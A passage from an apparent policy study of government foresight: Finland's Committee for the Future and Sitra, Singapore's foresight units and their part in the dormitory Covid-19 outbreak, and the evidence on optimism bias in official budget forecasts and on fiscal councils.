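| Report on the Future | A parliamentary resolution | Ministries' own staff time | The cabinet, through the Prime Minister's Office |
| Committee for the Future | Parliament's standing orders | Parliament, with about €70,000 a year for research | 17 MPs, whom the party groups nominate in proportion to their seats |
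| Sitra | An act of 1990 | An endowment worth €1,040 million at the end of 2025 | A supervisory board of MPs, which appoints the directors and the president |

Ministry officials write the Report on the Future, so it is as embedded in government as anything from Whitehall. The committee and Sitra are further from ministers, though not as far as the table might suggest. The governing parties usually have a majority in parliament and therefore in the committee. Parliament approves its standing orders again after each election and could abolish the committee by changing them. The opposition can still lead the committee, as it did in February 2026, when the chair came from the Left Alliance and the vice-chair from the Social Democrats, according to the committee's minutes, *Pöytäkirja TuVP 3/2026 vp* (2026).

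Sitra has the strongest protection. Its endowment came from the Bank of Finland and parliament, and it takes no tax revenue from the state budget, according to its annual report, *A Promise for the Future* (2026). A finance minister therefore can't close it to save money, as governments have often done with foresight units. But under rules in force since 2020 (Finlands författningssamling, *Lag om ändring av lagen om Jubileumsfonden för Finlands självständighet*, 2019), up to three of its five to seven directors can represent ministries, and the cabinet proposes them. The present seven-member board, listed in Sitra's *Administration*, includes the top civil servants of the finance and economy ministries and, as vice-chair, a state secretary from the Prime Minister's Office. These three can be outvoted, and the rules give them no special say over what Sitra publishes, but they help run a body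 whose warnings might concern their own departments.

### What the committee chooses to study

For *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (2020), the political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio went through the committee's documents and held fourteen interviews with members, chairs and senior officials. Unlike parliament's other committees, it doesn't examine bills. Its formal job is to answer the government's report, but it puts most of its effort into its own projects, which it chooses after more than six months of expert hearings and discussion. From 2000 to 2018 it issued 76 publications, on subjects from gene technology to municipal democracy. One of its latest, Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues' *Societal transformations 2026* (2026), covers a hundred radical technologies that might arrive by 2045.

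Koskimaa and Raunio think such a committee faces a dilemma. It can take on contested questions, which will probably divide its members into government and opposition, or it can keep the parties working together by choosing less contentious subjects and risk going unnoticed. The Finnish committee has mostly done the latter. Between 2000 and 2018, it sent other committees 82 formal statements, only one of which dealt with legislation. In a later study, *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking* (2024), the same researchers add that its project reports rarely make explicit political recommendations.

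Members like working this way. Koskimaa and Raunio liken the committee to an academic seminar. Their interviewees valued its distance from "petty party politics", and one called its slow pace the antithesis of Twitter politics. The parties probably have some influence over sensitive topics, but none of this required pressure from a minister. MPs who want to agree with each other can soften a draft out of courtesy as well as fear, and they have their own reasons to avoid blaming the government, since half of them may belong to its parties.

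The committee has low standing among other MPs. Few have time for its reports, which often run to more than a hundred pages, and some of its experiments have attracted ridicule. In 2021, for example, it invited two characters generated by the language model GPT-3 to discuss the United Nations' development goals. On a Friday morning in February 2026, only eight of its members were there for the roll call, too few for a quorum, though a single meeting is weak evidence. No MP wants to be seen as opposing work on the future, and the committee threatens no one. Koskimaa and Raunio write that it can be seen as a "harmless sideshow", and that this helps to explain why it has lasted.

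They also compare future committees and similar bodies in ten countries, and argue that such bodies last longer when they have less political power. The German Bundestag twice rejected a future committee because existing committees feared it would override them. With so few cases, most of them young, the pattern is plausible but not established. If it holds, though, answering to parliament replaces one kind of dependence with another, because a committee that embarrassed enough MPs might not survive the next vote on the standing orders.

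Any influence the committee has on laws is mostly indirect. Interviewees named reports on welfare reform, digital education and population whose ideas later appeared in government programmes. Members also carry what they learn into other jobs. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the 2020 study had sat on the committee, and one of them, Jyrki Katainen, said at its anniversary ball that it had left "a powerful mark" on him. Katainen and another of the four, Juha Sipilä, became party leaders while they were members, so the parties may simply have been sending the committee politicians who were already rising.

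### The reply of 2026

It is hard to find a case in which the committee told a government plainly that its policy was heading for disaster.

Koskimaa and Raunio describe none in either of their interview studies. The nearest recent example is the committee's response to the first part of the latest Report on the Future, which the government submitted in 2025.

That report contains four scenarios for 2045, including a "crumbling world". Its officials wrote frankly about foreign powers, including a fascist Russia and an "American nightmare" among the possible futures. The British government, by contrast, has not released its analysts' reported warning about tensions between India, China and Pakistan.

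The committee heard nearly sixty people and specifically asked experts what the report had left out. Nobody had that job in British pandemic planning. Their answers appear in the committee's reply, *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026). They thought the work was systematic and of high quality, but found three main weaknesses:

- The report gave no probabilities, which made it hard for decision-makers to set priorities.
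- It mentioned ecological tipping points, but did not treat sudden and irreversible damage as a main driver of any scenario. Several experts thought this left the danger under-represented, and pointed to rapid changes in the Arctic and the Baltic Sea.
- It concentrated on the outside world and said little about changes within Finland, such as ageing, low birth rates, trust in society and relations between generations. The experts regarded this as a choice of emphasis more than a fault.

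The last of these resembles the European Commission's habit of finding most threats abroad. But another of the experts' comments doesn't fit the dependence theory. They thought the report dwelt on risks and preparedness, and was conventional about opportunities, because officials had written it.

When parliament debated the reply in May 2026, a speaker presenting it said the committee shared the experts' wish for a more systematic assessment of probabilities (*Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd*, 2026). Parliament then adopted the committee's eight demands on the government (*Eduskunnan kirjelmä EK 25/2026 vp*, 2026). They include better preparation for the changes AI will bring and a law on responsibility to future generations, but not probability assessments. They cover tipping points only through a general request to adapt food supplies and other critical functions to "ecocrises". The committee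 had published the criticism in full but left the sharpest parts out of the text that ministers have to answer.

It is too early to know what the government will do with the rest. Such demands stay in force across elections until the committee releases the government from them, and ministers report on them every year. The demands seem to work best when they concern procedure. For example, all the ministries prepared the 2025 report together because parliament had asked for that in an earlier resolution. Demands about policy tend to be vague, and often no single ministry is responsible for them, so it is harder to tell whether anyone has met them.

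Outsiders can at least follow the whole exchange, from the government's scenarios to the experts' objections and the final vote, which they could not do in a closed executive system such as Singapore's.

### The impact gap

The OECD studied how well the Finnish government turns foresight into decisions. For *Towards an anticipatory innovation governance model in Finland* (2021), it conducted interviews and then checked the findings between February and April that year in ten workshops on subjects such as budgets, public trust and the continuity of reforms. The final report, *Anticipatory Innovation Governance Model in Finland*, identifies six main challenges. One is a "strategic foresight impact gap", by which the OECD means the limits on individuals, groups and institutions that keep good knowledge about the future out of policy-making. The OECD notes that even if there is plenty of foresight,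 people also need time to absorb what it implies.

The OECD based these findings on interviews and did not trace particular warnings through to decisions. But Finland's National Audit Office (NAOF 2022) similarly found that foresight in central government was not yet consistent or systematic in its purpose, methods or results. The think tank Demos Helsinki points out that the OECD's findings also match parts of a 2020 study of foresight across the country.

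The gap between foresight and decisions fits neither theory well. Distance from ministers evidently doesn't get foresight used. But the officials who write the Report on the Future work in the ministries, with ample access, and their work also has trouble reaching decisions. The OECD saw the same problem in other governments, so Finland's arrangements are unlikely to be the main cause.

Poor timing explains part of it. The government usually publishes its report in the middle of a term, and the committee's reply arrives near the end, when parliament is busy and ministers have little time left to act. Under one of the eight demands of 2026, the broad scenarios would come out about a year before an election, in time to inform the next coalition's programme. A second report, on a theme chosen in the coalition talks, would follow at the start of the term, leaving time to carry out its proposals.

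### Sitra turns towards growth

Sitra's legal purpose has long included economic growth as well as exploring Finland's future options. Its 2024 strategy shifted the balance towards growth and giving out money. In 2025 Sitra committed €50 million over three years to making public services more productive with data and AI, and €150 million to funds that invest in growing Finnish companies. Its grants should rise from €8 million in 2025 to about €25 million in 2027. To pay for this, Sitra is cutting its domestic staff, which will be about a third smaller by the end of 2026 than in 2024.

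The 2025 cuts fell on support staff, and Sitra shows no sign of having given up foresight. It published a new edition of *Megatrends*, its best-known report, in January 2026, and has started a series of shorter reviews on subjects including security and young people's declining faith in the future. But it now has more to lose from some kinds of bad news. It expects its AI programme to produce direct gains of €500 million by 2030. If AI in public services turned out to be wasteful or dangerous, Sitra would have to warn the country about a policy it was paying for, which would be uncomfortable even if no minister were involved.

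The government plans to count Sitra's research grants towards the state's target for research spending, according to the tax news site RegFollower, which puts the effect at about €15 million in 2027. That would give ministers a reason to care how Sitra, an independent fund, spends its income.

The wider research budget is growing, though little of the money is for advice to government. Official figures on Hankeikkuna (2025), the state's project website, show total state funding for research and development rising by 9% to €3,171 million. Research to support the government's decisions stays at €6 million, about 0.2% of the total, and universities lose €30 million of core funding in 2026. In August 2025 the finance minister, Riikka Purra, proposed delaying the spending target from 2030 to 2035. Heli Koski of the Research Institute of the Finnish Economy told Helsinki Times, in *Economists warn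 Purra's budget cuts threaten growth targets*, that the cuts were incompatible with the government's aims for growth. This blunt warning to a minister in office came from an economist outside the three-part system. The government kept the 2030 date but slowed the increase.

Parliament doesn't watch Sitra very closely. On 28 May 2026 Mika Lintilä, the chair of Sitra's supervisory board, presented the annual report to the chamber and said that people listen to Sitra. The only other speaker, an MP from Lintilä's own party, said he had stayed partly so that Lintilä would not have to address an empty hall, according to the minutes, *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 57/2026 vp* (2026). The debate lasted eight minutes. Parliament is unlikely to censor Sitra's warnings if it pays this little attention, but it may also miss them.

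### Consensus or design?

Finland's unusually cooperative politics, rather than its institutions, might explain most of this. Koskimaa and Raunio class the Eduskunta as a "working parliament", in which committees do the serious work and government and opposition parties often cooperate. Such a country might have civil exchanges about the future under almost any rules.

Two comparisons suggest that the rules matter too. Ordinary Eduskunta committees share the same political culture, but they meet behind closed doors and their members are expected to follow the party line. The Committee for the Future holds open seminars and largely ignores party lines, probably because it has no bills to fight over and attracts MPs who enjoy that sort of work. Sweden, which also has a consensual Nordic parliament, left foresight to the executive, and new governments usually stopped their predecessors' projects.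 The Swedish evidence comes from a single interviewee, but it fits the European Commission's history of closing one unit after another.

However, the Finnish model may depend on Finland's political culture, which is a reason to be cautious about copying it, including for AI institutes. Paloheimo needed signatures from most of parliament, and he might not have got them in a more divided one. The US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972, but a new majority closed it in the mid-1990s, citing the budget and the office's perceived politicisation.

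Consensus explains why the committee is mild better than it explains why the committee has survived. MPs in a more combative parliament might attack the government's plans more readily, but ministers would then find it easier to dismiss their criticism as partisan.

*A More Future-Oriented Legislature* (Hanretty and Koskimaa, 2025) separates the committee's effect from that of the surrounding culture by comparing how much the same MPs talked about the future in the main chamber before, during and after serving on the committee. Consensus politics can't easily explain a difference, because the MPs were speaking in the same parliament throughout. Membership added roughly one sentence about the future in every three hundred, though those sentences weren't necessarily warnings.

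## Singapore: foresight inside the Prime Minister's Office

Finland's government publishes its scenarios and MPs respond to them in public, but Singapore does most of this work inside the civil service. Its central foresight unit has been in the Prime Minister's Office since 1995, and its main readers are ministers and senior officials. No unit in Britain, Brussels or Finland is as fully embedded. Singapore's warnings should therefore get an unusually good hearing if the access theory is right, and its officials should find unwelcome warnings unusually hard to give if the dependence theory is right. Most of the evidence is out of public view because the work is done internally.

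### From Shell's scenarios to a think tank in government

In the 1980s Peter Ho, then a senior official in the defence ministry, wrote a paper proposing the scenario planning method used by the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. The ministry bought equipment ten to fifteen years ahead, so it had a use for the method. According to the Singapore Public Service Division's *Conversations for the Future* (2011), an official history to which Ho contributed, the government approved scenario planning for wider use in 1993. Two years later it created a Scenario Planning Office under the Prime Minister. Ho went on to head the civil service and became the system's main champion.

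The office launched its first national scenarios in 1997. Its staff had found that decision-makers paid more attention to geopolitics and the economy than to national identity and community ties. In "Hotel Singapore", the country was rich and cosmopolitan, but its citizens felt little more attached to it than hotel guests. In "A Home Divided", people were loyal to their own communities and only weakly to the nation. An embedded unit was telling its superiors that they had neglected these subjects, which is a modest sign of independence. Neither scenario has another party in government, at least as the official history describes them.

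Ho then lost some confidence in the method, because scenario planners had not anticipated the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the attacks of September 2001 or the SARS outbreak of 2003. He concluded that scenarios tended to extend present trends too smoothly. A national exercise also took about two years, which left little room for updates.

In 2004 the government launched the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, part of a national security secretariat in the Prime Minister's Office. It gave analysts software for searching large collections of documents for weak signals, the early hints of a coming shock. Officials planned to link twenty agencies, including those that watched for disease, terrorism and cyberattacks, through one classified and one open network. An early case study explored how bird flu might enter the country. Officials expected the programme to make surprises rarer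 and smaller, not to end them. By 2013 the programme had split its scanning centre in two, an official told the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (2013). One half published on emerging risks and the other trained and supported policy-makers.

The Centre for Strategic Futures followed in 2009. According to its *Who We Are*, the government wanted it to study possible blind spots, pursue open-ended research and try out new methods. It had about a dozen staff when the Brunswick Group's *What are the odds* profiled it. The Public Service Division describes it as "tolerated but not embraced" by the rest of government, a phrase from Shell's scenario team, and considers this a necessary balance. The centre's freedom does depend on senior officials' tolerance, which they can withdraw.

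### How scenarios reach ministries and budgets

Decision-makers take part in a national scenario exercise from the start. A team of civil servants from several agencies interviews ministers, permanent secretaries (the top officials in each ministry) and some outsiders. It then researches the forces that might affect Singapore and presents its work at intervals for comment. By the time the scenarios appear, their intended readers have already discussed them, which makes them harder to ignore. Those readers have also had several chances to object to a passage before anyone else sees it.

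Since 1997 ministries have had to review their strategies against the national scenarios. After 2003 the scenario office, renamed the Strategic Policy Office, set up teams from several ministries to follow up the main issues. It also worked with the finance ministry to connect strategy to the budget. Each ministry gets a "block budget", a spending ceiling within which it sets its own priorities. The finance ministry later got its own foresight unit, whose job, according to the School of International Futures, is to build futures work into budgeting.

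A separate process for ranking risks began in 2004. The first version to cover the whole government listed so many connected risks that some senior decision-makers called the result an incomprehensible "spaghetti bowl". Later versions kept only risks that could do serious damage across several policy areas.

Staff also take their foresight experience with them when they move between ministries. Charlene Han, the government's Director of Futures, is also its Director of Strategic Planning, and previously worked on information, housing and early childhood policy. Terence Poon, who heads the centre, has done foresight work there, at the trade ministry and at a university. People with such careers know how ministries work and whom to approach. They may also later work for a ministry whose plans they once criticised.

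Singapore has built more routes from foresight to decisions than most governments, but there is less evidence that foresight changed those decisions. Habegger (2010), in *Strategic Foresight in Public Policy*, compared Singapore with Britain and the Netherlands and distinguished between foresight that gives policy-makers better knowledge and foresight that helps them learn together and form a common view. Singapore's interviews and workshops are well suited to the second. In Britain at that time, each Foresight project needed a sponsoring minister and a published action plan, and the team held a meeting a year later to review progress. The Dutch had run a single national scan, in which the public could comment on a list of about 150 problems and opportunities. Singapore's foresight was the most closely tied to budgets of the three, though outsiders could check less of it than in Britain.

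Newer studies are mostly favourable and rely heavily on insiders. Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery (2021), in *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice*, call Singapore's system "extremely successful" and credit its closeness to the most important decision-makers. They consulted practitioners, including an expert from the centre, and acknowledge that their interviewees were not a representative sample. A Demos Helsinki comparison of Singapore and Finland, written partly by staff of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, is less favourable. It argues that both countries struggled to turn foresight into decisions, though its detailed examples come mainly from Finland.

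### Peter Ho and the black elephant

Ho calls an ignored danger a "black elephant", a cross between a black swan, which is a momentous event that nobody foresaw, and the elephant in the room. In a lecture summarised by the Institute of Policy Studies (2017), he defined it as a problem that people can see but pretend not to. His 2008 Civil Service College essay, *Governance at the Leading Edge*, gives some possible examples, although he did not use the term for them. Singapore's low birth rate, ageing population and long-term energy supply had all looked like black swans when officials first noticed them, but no longer did. Because the government now knew about these problems, poor scanning could hardly explain a failure to deal with them.

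The official history attributes such failures mostly to people's tendency to give too little weight to distant harms and to notice evidence that fits what they already believe. Policy-makers also have little incentive to worry about a problem that will arrive after they have changed jobs. Ho complained to GovInsider's *Revealed* that planners get no credit for the problems they help to avoid.

If he is right, more independence would not help much. A foresight unit has to keep returning to an unwelcome subject until somebody acts, and it can do that only while its readers trust it. The Civil Service College's *New Capabilities in Strategic Leadership* lists "challenge conformist thinking" among the roles Ho gives the centre. Prítyi and colleagues accept that a unit can play this role without formal independence if leaders trust it and understand what foresight is for. They cite the Netherlands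 and Germany as countries that rely on some independence instead.

Defenders of a closed system can add the argument that British officials made for keeping their scanning minutes private, that secrecy makes people franker.

But the black elephant explains only why people ignore a danger after someone has pointed it out. Foresight staff are officials too, and whatever leads a ministry to ignore a problem could also lead them to leave it out of a scenario.

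### Why outsiders can't tell frankness from conformity

The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959, which has probably helped the country's foresight units survive. Unlike the European Commission's short-lived units, Singapore's have grown and occasionally changed their names. However, an official in Singapore can expect to serve the same party for a whole career, whereas a British official who annoys one government may be useful to the next.

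Career incentives could help or hinder warning. The School of International Futures found that Singapore's civil service regards foresight skills as helpful for promotion, which should attract able people to the work. But in a small civil service, the person who decides whether an alarming scenario shows imagination or poor judgement may also influence its author's next job. Permanent secretaries and other senior officials sit on the centre's advisory board. The Civil Service College's *The Future of Futures* describes the newer units elsewhere in government as serving the needs of their own management.

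Senior officials also help to choose the topics. By 2011 the centre was asking a group of public sector leaders to rank emerging issues by impact, likelihood and how much they would surprise the government. The last criterion is clever because it favours subjects that agencies have neglected. The centre also kept watching the issues that ranked low, in case they were blind spots. Even so, leaders who refuse to imagine an event are unlikely to rank it highly.

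The system does let some outsiders in. The centre's fellows include the historian Adam Tooze and the science fiction writer Ken Liu. Officials from the scanning programme helped oversee a graduate course at Nanyang Technological University, which now hosts Singapore's AI safety institute. But the centre calls its fellows "long-time friends", and Demos Helsinki found that foresight in both Singapore and Finland was largely done by a small group with similar backgrounds and worldviews. Such a group might agree with ministers without feeling pressure to.

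These suspicions are hard to test because Singapore has no general freedom of information law like the one Green Alliance used to obtain Britain's ecosystem assessment. The centre does publish, and some official writing is fairly candid. The 2011 history mentions "tensions due to an influx of foreigners" and raises the question of why, after years of workshops, the government was still not adept at anticipating the future. The centre's handbook of methods, *Thinking About Tomorrow*, invites readers to disagree with it. These publications show how officials study the future, but reveal much less about what they have told ministers.

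### Infection in the dormitories

Singapore's government had good reason to expect a pandemic before Covid-19. SARS had helped to prompt its scanning programme, and the Public Service Division credits the memory of SARS with the country's vigorous response to swine flu in 2009. The response to Covid-19 also started quickly. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *White Paper on Singapore's Response to COVID-19* (2023), health officials noticed reports of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. A taskforce of ministers was at work by 22 January, the day before Singapore's first case.

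Roughly 300,000 migrant workers lived in dormitories, many of them sharing crowded rooms and bathrooms. Officials detected the first case there on 8 February. They followed procedures written after SARS and believed these would be enough, because the prevailing view was that people without symptoms could not pass on the virus. They also had no combined record of workers with respiratory symptoms, some of whom had gone to charities for treatment, so they could not rely on the usual early signs. Without better information, they felt unable to justify restricting movement into and out of the dormitories.

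At least one group warned them publicly. In late March, days before officials found the first cluster, the migrant workers' charity Transient Workers Count Too wrote to *The Straits Times* that crowded living conditions left workers vulnerable to infection. On 5 April the government locked down two dormitories, and over the next three days the virus spread to at least nine more. By the end of the year nearly half the residents had caught it and two had died.

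The charity's letter probably came too late to prevent the first outbreaks, but the crowding it described was not new. To that extent, the dormitories fit Ho's definition of a black elephant. They did not fit it perfectly, because in February nobody could be sure how readily people without symptoms spread the virus, so a unit that had studied the dormitories might still have underestimated the danger. But even a respiratory disease that spread only from people with symptoms would have threatened men who slept and washed so close together.

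Some of what the government did not know had nothing to do with the virus. Dormitory operators held the housing data, so the government did not know which block a worker lived in, let alone which room. It knew even less about workers in temporary quarters on construction sites. Officials could have discovered these gaps in a desk exercise at any time after SARS, but they trusted too much in the procedures they had drawn from that outbreak. The Public Service Division had observed in 2011 that governments sometimes learn the wrong lessons from a crisis, citing the foreign reserves that Asian states built up after 1997.

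### What the White Paper admitted

The Prime Minister's Office wrote the government's White Paper, published in March 2023, drawing on a review for which Ho had interviewed ministers and civil servants. In it, the government concedes that the early precautions in the dormitories were "insufficient" and that the outbreak "had every possibility of becoming a major disaster". The paper says officials should have looked harder and tested samples of residents earlier, and could have eased some of the later restrictions on workers sooner.

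The White Paper also concedes that the government may have put too much weight on livelihoods when it tightened the borders country by country, and that it could have been less definite in telling healthy people they did not need masks. Petir's *PAP Govt's Covid-19 White Paper is a frank, honest evaluation* (2023) gives the governing party's verdict in its title. Khalik (2023), in *Singapore flags errors, good calls and lessons*, reported "near disastrous stumbles" in the dormitories. Perera, an opposition MP, welcomed part of the admission in his speech *On the Covid White Paper*, but pointed out that the last restrictions on workers' movements had ended only on 1 March 2023, a week before the White Paper came out, although the workers' vaccination rate had been higher than the national average.

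The paper is much less informative about warnings. Its account of the dormitories mentions no earlier warning from the scanning programme, the centre, the manpower ministry or the charities. It uses "we" throughout, so readers cannot tell which ministry trusted the SARS procedures or whether anyone objected. It mentions "multiple intense debates" during the pandemic without identifying the sides. Hallett's inquiry, by contrast, revealed which British adviser had complained to the Prime Minister and in which month.

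Ho was poorly placed to judge whether the centre's foresight had failed, because he had founded it and remained its senior adviser. He did understand the government better than most outsiders could, and he had retired from the civil service in 2010 and was not judging his own decisions about the dormitories. Parliament offered a further check, but on the government's terms. In *Opening Speech by DPM Lawrence Wong at the Debate on the Motion*, Wong (2023), who had co-chaired the taskforce that ran the response, asked MPs to endorse the paper and affirm the government's effort to learn.

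The review accompanied real changes. The manpower ministry set up a new primary healthcare system for migrant workers, and RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, describes efforts to improve their living conditions. The review and these changes are good evidence that the government can admit a mistake and act on it. They are weaker evidence of a willingness to warn, because by 2023 the public already knew what had happened in the dormitories.

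### Which stages the public can judge

Outsiders can only partly judge the choice of topics. They know about the 1997 scenarios and some of the issues on the centre's 2011 list, such as cyber-terrorism and an energy crisis, but not everything that leaders voted down. They see almost nothing of drafting and clearance. Nobody has leaked a draft to compare with a published text, as journalists did with Britain's ecosystem assessment. The centre publishes methods and summaries, but outsiders cannot tell how much it holds back. The official accounts explain in detail how warnings are supposed to reach budgets, but they seldom trace a warning that did.

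The charity warned about the dormitories, but its warning was not acted on. The government's own foresight staff may have overlooked the dormitories, softened what they wrote about them, or given a clear warning that ministries set aside. A clear warning that was set aside would fit Ho's theory, while a softened one would fit his critics'. An oversight would fit either theory, since staff can miss a subject by accident or learn to avoid it.

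## Official economic forecasts, where the bias has been measured

Finance ministries' forecasts are easier to check for bias than the work of horizon-scanning units. The ministries forecast economic growth every year, and statisticians later publish the actual figure. Scenarios are hard to mark right or wrong even when they are public, and nobody outside Singapore's government can count the warnings its planners softened. The officials who write the growth forecasts work for ministers who care a great deal about the answer, because slow growth reduces tax revenue, which leads to spending cuts, higher taxes or more borrowing. A low forecast is therefore a small, unwelcome warning, and economists have hundreds of forecasts to examine.

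### What bias means

Bias is the average of forecast minus outcome. It differs from inaccuracy, as an example with invented growth figures shows.

| | Actual growth | Ministry's forecast | Error | Independent forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.5% | 2.5% | +1.0 | 2.5% | +1.0 |
| Year 2 | 2.5% | 2.0% | −0.5 | 1.0% | −1.5 |
| Year 3 | 1.0% | 2.0% | +1.0 | 1.5% | +0.5 |
| Average | | | +0.5 | | 0 |

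The ministry's forecasts are biased by half a percentage point. The independent forecaster's typical error is larger (1.0 points against 0.8), but its forecasts have no bias because its errors go in both directions and cancel out.

In practice, three years would be far too short a record. *Improving fiscal policy in the EU* (Jonung and Larch, 2004) suggests judging a forecaster over about five years, but even that looks short. The one-year growth forecasts in the paper's data typically missed by about 1.4 percentage points. If each year's miss is independent of the last, the five-year average is uncertain by about 0.6 points (1.4 divided by the square root of five), too much to reliably detect a bias of half a point. It would take about thirty years for the uncertainty to fall to half the size of the bias, the usual standard for calling a result significant. Researchers get round this by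 combining data from many countries.

### Finance ministries expect too much

Jonung and Larch compared the growth forecasts behind the budgets of the four largest EU economies with actual growth from 1987 to 2004. The Italian government overestimated growth one year ahead by an average of 0.76 percentage points, the German by 0.61 and the French by 0.42. In Belgium, the Netherlands and Austria, where independent agencies wrote the official forecasts, the average errors were 0.30, −0.18 and −0.10, none statistically distinguishable from zero. The Belgian figure is not far below the French one, so the contrast is less sharp than Jonung and Larch suggest. All three agencies received most of their money from the government, so public funding alone does not seem to bias forecasts.

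The British Treasury doesn't fit the dependence theory either. It wrote its forecasts in-house and published them in March, earlier in the year than the other three governments, yet its average error was −0.04.

Optimistic forecasts can raise deficits because governments plan their spending around them and seldom cut it when growth disappoints. Jonung and Larch estimated that the bias added 0.2 to 0.3% of GDP to the German and Italian deficits each year. A discussant of their paper, in slides also titled *Improving fiscal policy in the EU* (2013), accepted that growth forecasts were too optimistic but was less persuaded about the effect on deficits. The discussant also questioned Jonung and Larch's proposal to let the European Commission, where they both worked, do the forecasting. According to the slides, the Commission clearly outperformed only the German government, which overestimated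 growth by 0.95 points on average while the Commission overestimated it by 0.24.

One question in the slides was why the paper covered so few countries. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) covered 33 countries and examined forecasts of both growth and the budget balance up to three years ahead. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) then focused on 17 European countries with at least ten years of data. Positive numbers in the table mean governments were too optimistic.

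| | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 33 countries (Frankel), percentage points | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Budget balance, 33 countries (Frankel), % of GDP | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Budget balance, 17 European countries (Frankel and Schreger), % of GDP | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

Honest forecasters also make larger mistakes about more distant years, but their mistakes should average out, and the official forecasters' did not. Frankel thinks real uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. The bias was also worse in booms, which officials tended to treat as permanent.

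British and American budget forecasts for three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP. This was roughly the size of the deficits the two countries ran, so both governments kept predicting that their deficits would end, and they did not. The British Treasury could therefore be unbiased about next year's growth and badly wrong about the budget three years ahead. Frankel's data run to 2009 and include the financial crisis, which explains some of the error. But private forecasters are less likely to publish their own figures for a budget three years away than for next year's growth, and a minister is less likely to still be in office when the budget forecast is checked.

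Frankel found that Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic about their budgets on average. According to earlier studies he reviews, Canada underestimated its deficits until the early 1990s, then overestimated them for a decade after committing itself to balancing the budget, perhaps to avoid missing that target. Like the American intelligence chiefs who exaggerated threats, forecasters seem to favour whatever suits their government, even if it is pessimistic. *Authorities' fiscal forecasts in Latin America* (Hadzi-Vaskov, Ricci and colleagues, 2023) found no general optimism in six countries between 2000 and 2018.

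Frankel held up Chile as the example to follow. Since 2000 its government has had to save extra revenue when output or the price of copper is above its long-run trend, and two panels of outside experts estimate the trends. Chilean forecasts underestimated growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year. But that average includes forecasts from as early as 1977, long before the panels existed, so the panels cannot be the only reason for it.

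### A ceiling of three per cent

The euro countries' deficit forecasts help explain why officials bias their numbers. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, deficits are supposed to stay below 3% of GDP, and a government that forecasts a breach risks a public reprimand. Frankel and Schreger found only one case before the financial crisis in which a euro government forecast a breach two years ahead, though actual deficits exceeded the limit more often.

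Euro governments whose deficits already exceeded the ceiling were the most optimistic. The optimistic bias in their forecasts for the following year was larger, by 1.7% of GDP, than that of European governments outside the euro with equally large deficits. This gap suggests that the rule itself added to the bias, because it gave governments a reason to avoid forecasting a deficit above the ceiling. A large deficit tempts any finance minister to promise improvement, but that temptation applied to both groups.

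### Do fiscal councils help?

A fiscal council is a non-partisan public body that checks a government's budget plans and often makes forecasts or assesses the official ones. There were 39 by the end of 2016, two thirds of them founded since 2007. If dependence on ministers causes the bias, these councils should reduce it.

Councils that publish a rival budget forecast appear to reduce the bias a great deal. Frankel and Schreger tested whether governments' own forecasts were more realistic in countries with such a council. Their estimates imply that a council reduced the bias by roughly 1.3% of GDP for a euro member one year ahead, and 1.5% two years ahead. For euro governments already in breach of the ceiling, the reduction was about 2.7%. Frankel and Schreger report a reduction of more than 2% among euro members, but that figure measures how much more a council helped in the euro area than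 elsewhere. Elsewhere, governments with a council were about 1% of GDP more optimistic than those without one, so the two estimates have to be added together to get the effect for a euro member.

Something other than councils may explain the differences in these comparisons. As Frankel and Schreger concede, a country that values honest forecasts will probably bias them less and also be more willing to set up a council. The Netherlands might have produced sober forecasts under any arrangement.

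One way to avoid this problem is to compare each country's forecasts before and after it had a council. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) did this for 27 EU countries, allowing for events that affected all of them in the same year. In the simple averages, budget forecasts were about 0.7% of GDP less optimistic where a council existed. The before-and-after comparison gave almost the same estimate, but it was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. The effect on optimism about growth was also indistinguishable from zero. Slightly stronger evidence suggested that councils made budget forecasts more accurate, reducing errors in either direction by about 1% of GDP.

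EU law offers another way to deal with this problem, because after the debt crisis it pushed member states to create independent councils that some might never have chosen. If these councils also worked, a government's existing preference for honesty would be an unlikely explanation. Beetsma and colleagues tried to compare the imposed councils with those that governments had chosen to create, but there were too few of each to find a reliable difference.

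More recent studies disagree. Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026), in *Does oversight pay off?*, compared 55 European and Latin American countries that introduced councils at different times, or not at all, between 1998 and 2019. Errors in growth forecasts fell within two years of a council's creation, and errors in revenue and spending forecasts fell after four or five. A government might create a council just when it has resolved to be more careful, so even this design can't prove that the council reduced the errors. But such a government could improve its forecasts immediately, and the delay fits better with Metz and colleagues' explanation that officials change their habits after years of public scrutiny. Lorenti, Mora-Ruano and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Forecast Errors in the Eurozone*, studied eleven euro countries from 1999 to 2020. They concluded that monetary policy had made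 budget forecasts more prudent and that councils had not.

Councils probably make official forecasts more accurate. It is less certain that they also remove the bias towards good news, which is the kind of error that resembles a loss of willingness to warn.

### Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility

Until 2010 Treasury officials prepared Britain's official forecast, and the chancellor had final say over it. George Osborne, the new chancellor, accused his predecessors of massaging the figures and gave the job to a new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR also checks the Treasury's estimates of what each Budget measure will cost and judges whether the government is on course to meet its own targets.

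The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 gives the OBR unusually strong protection. The OBR must work objectively, transparently and impartially, but has complete discretion over how it does so. It has a right to the government information it needs, and the chancellor cannot appoint or dismiss its three senior members without the consent of a committee of MPs. However, the Act bars the OBR from considering what would happen under policies other than the government's, so it can warn that a plan will miss its target but not that another plan would do better.

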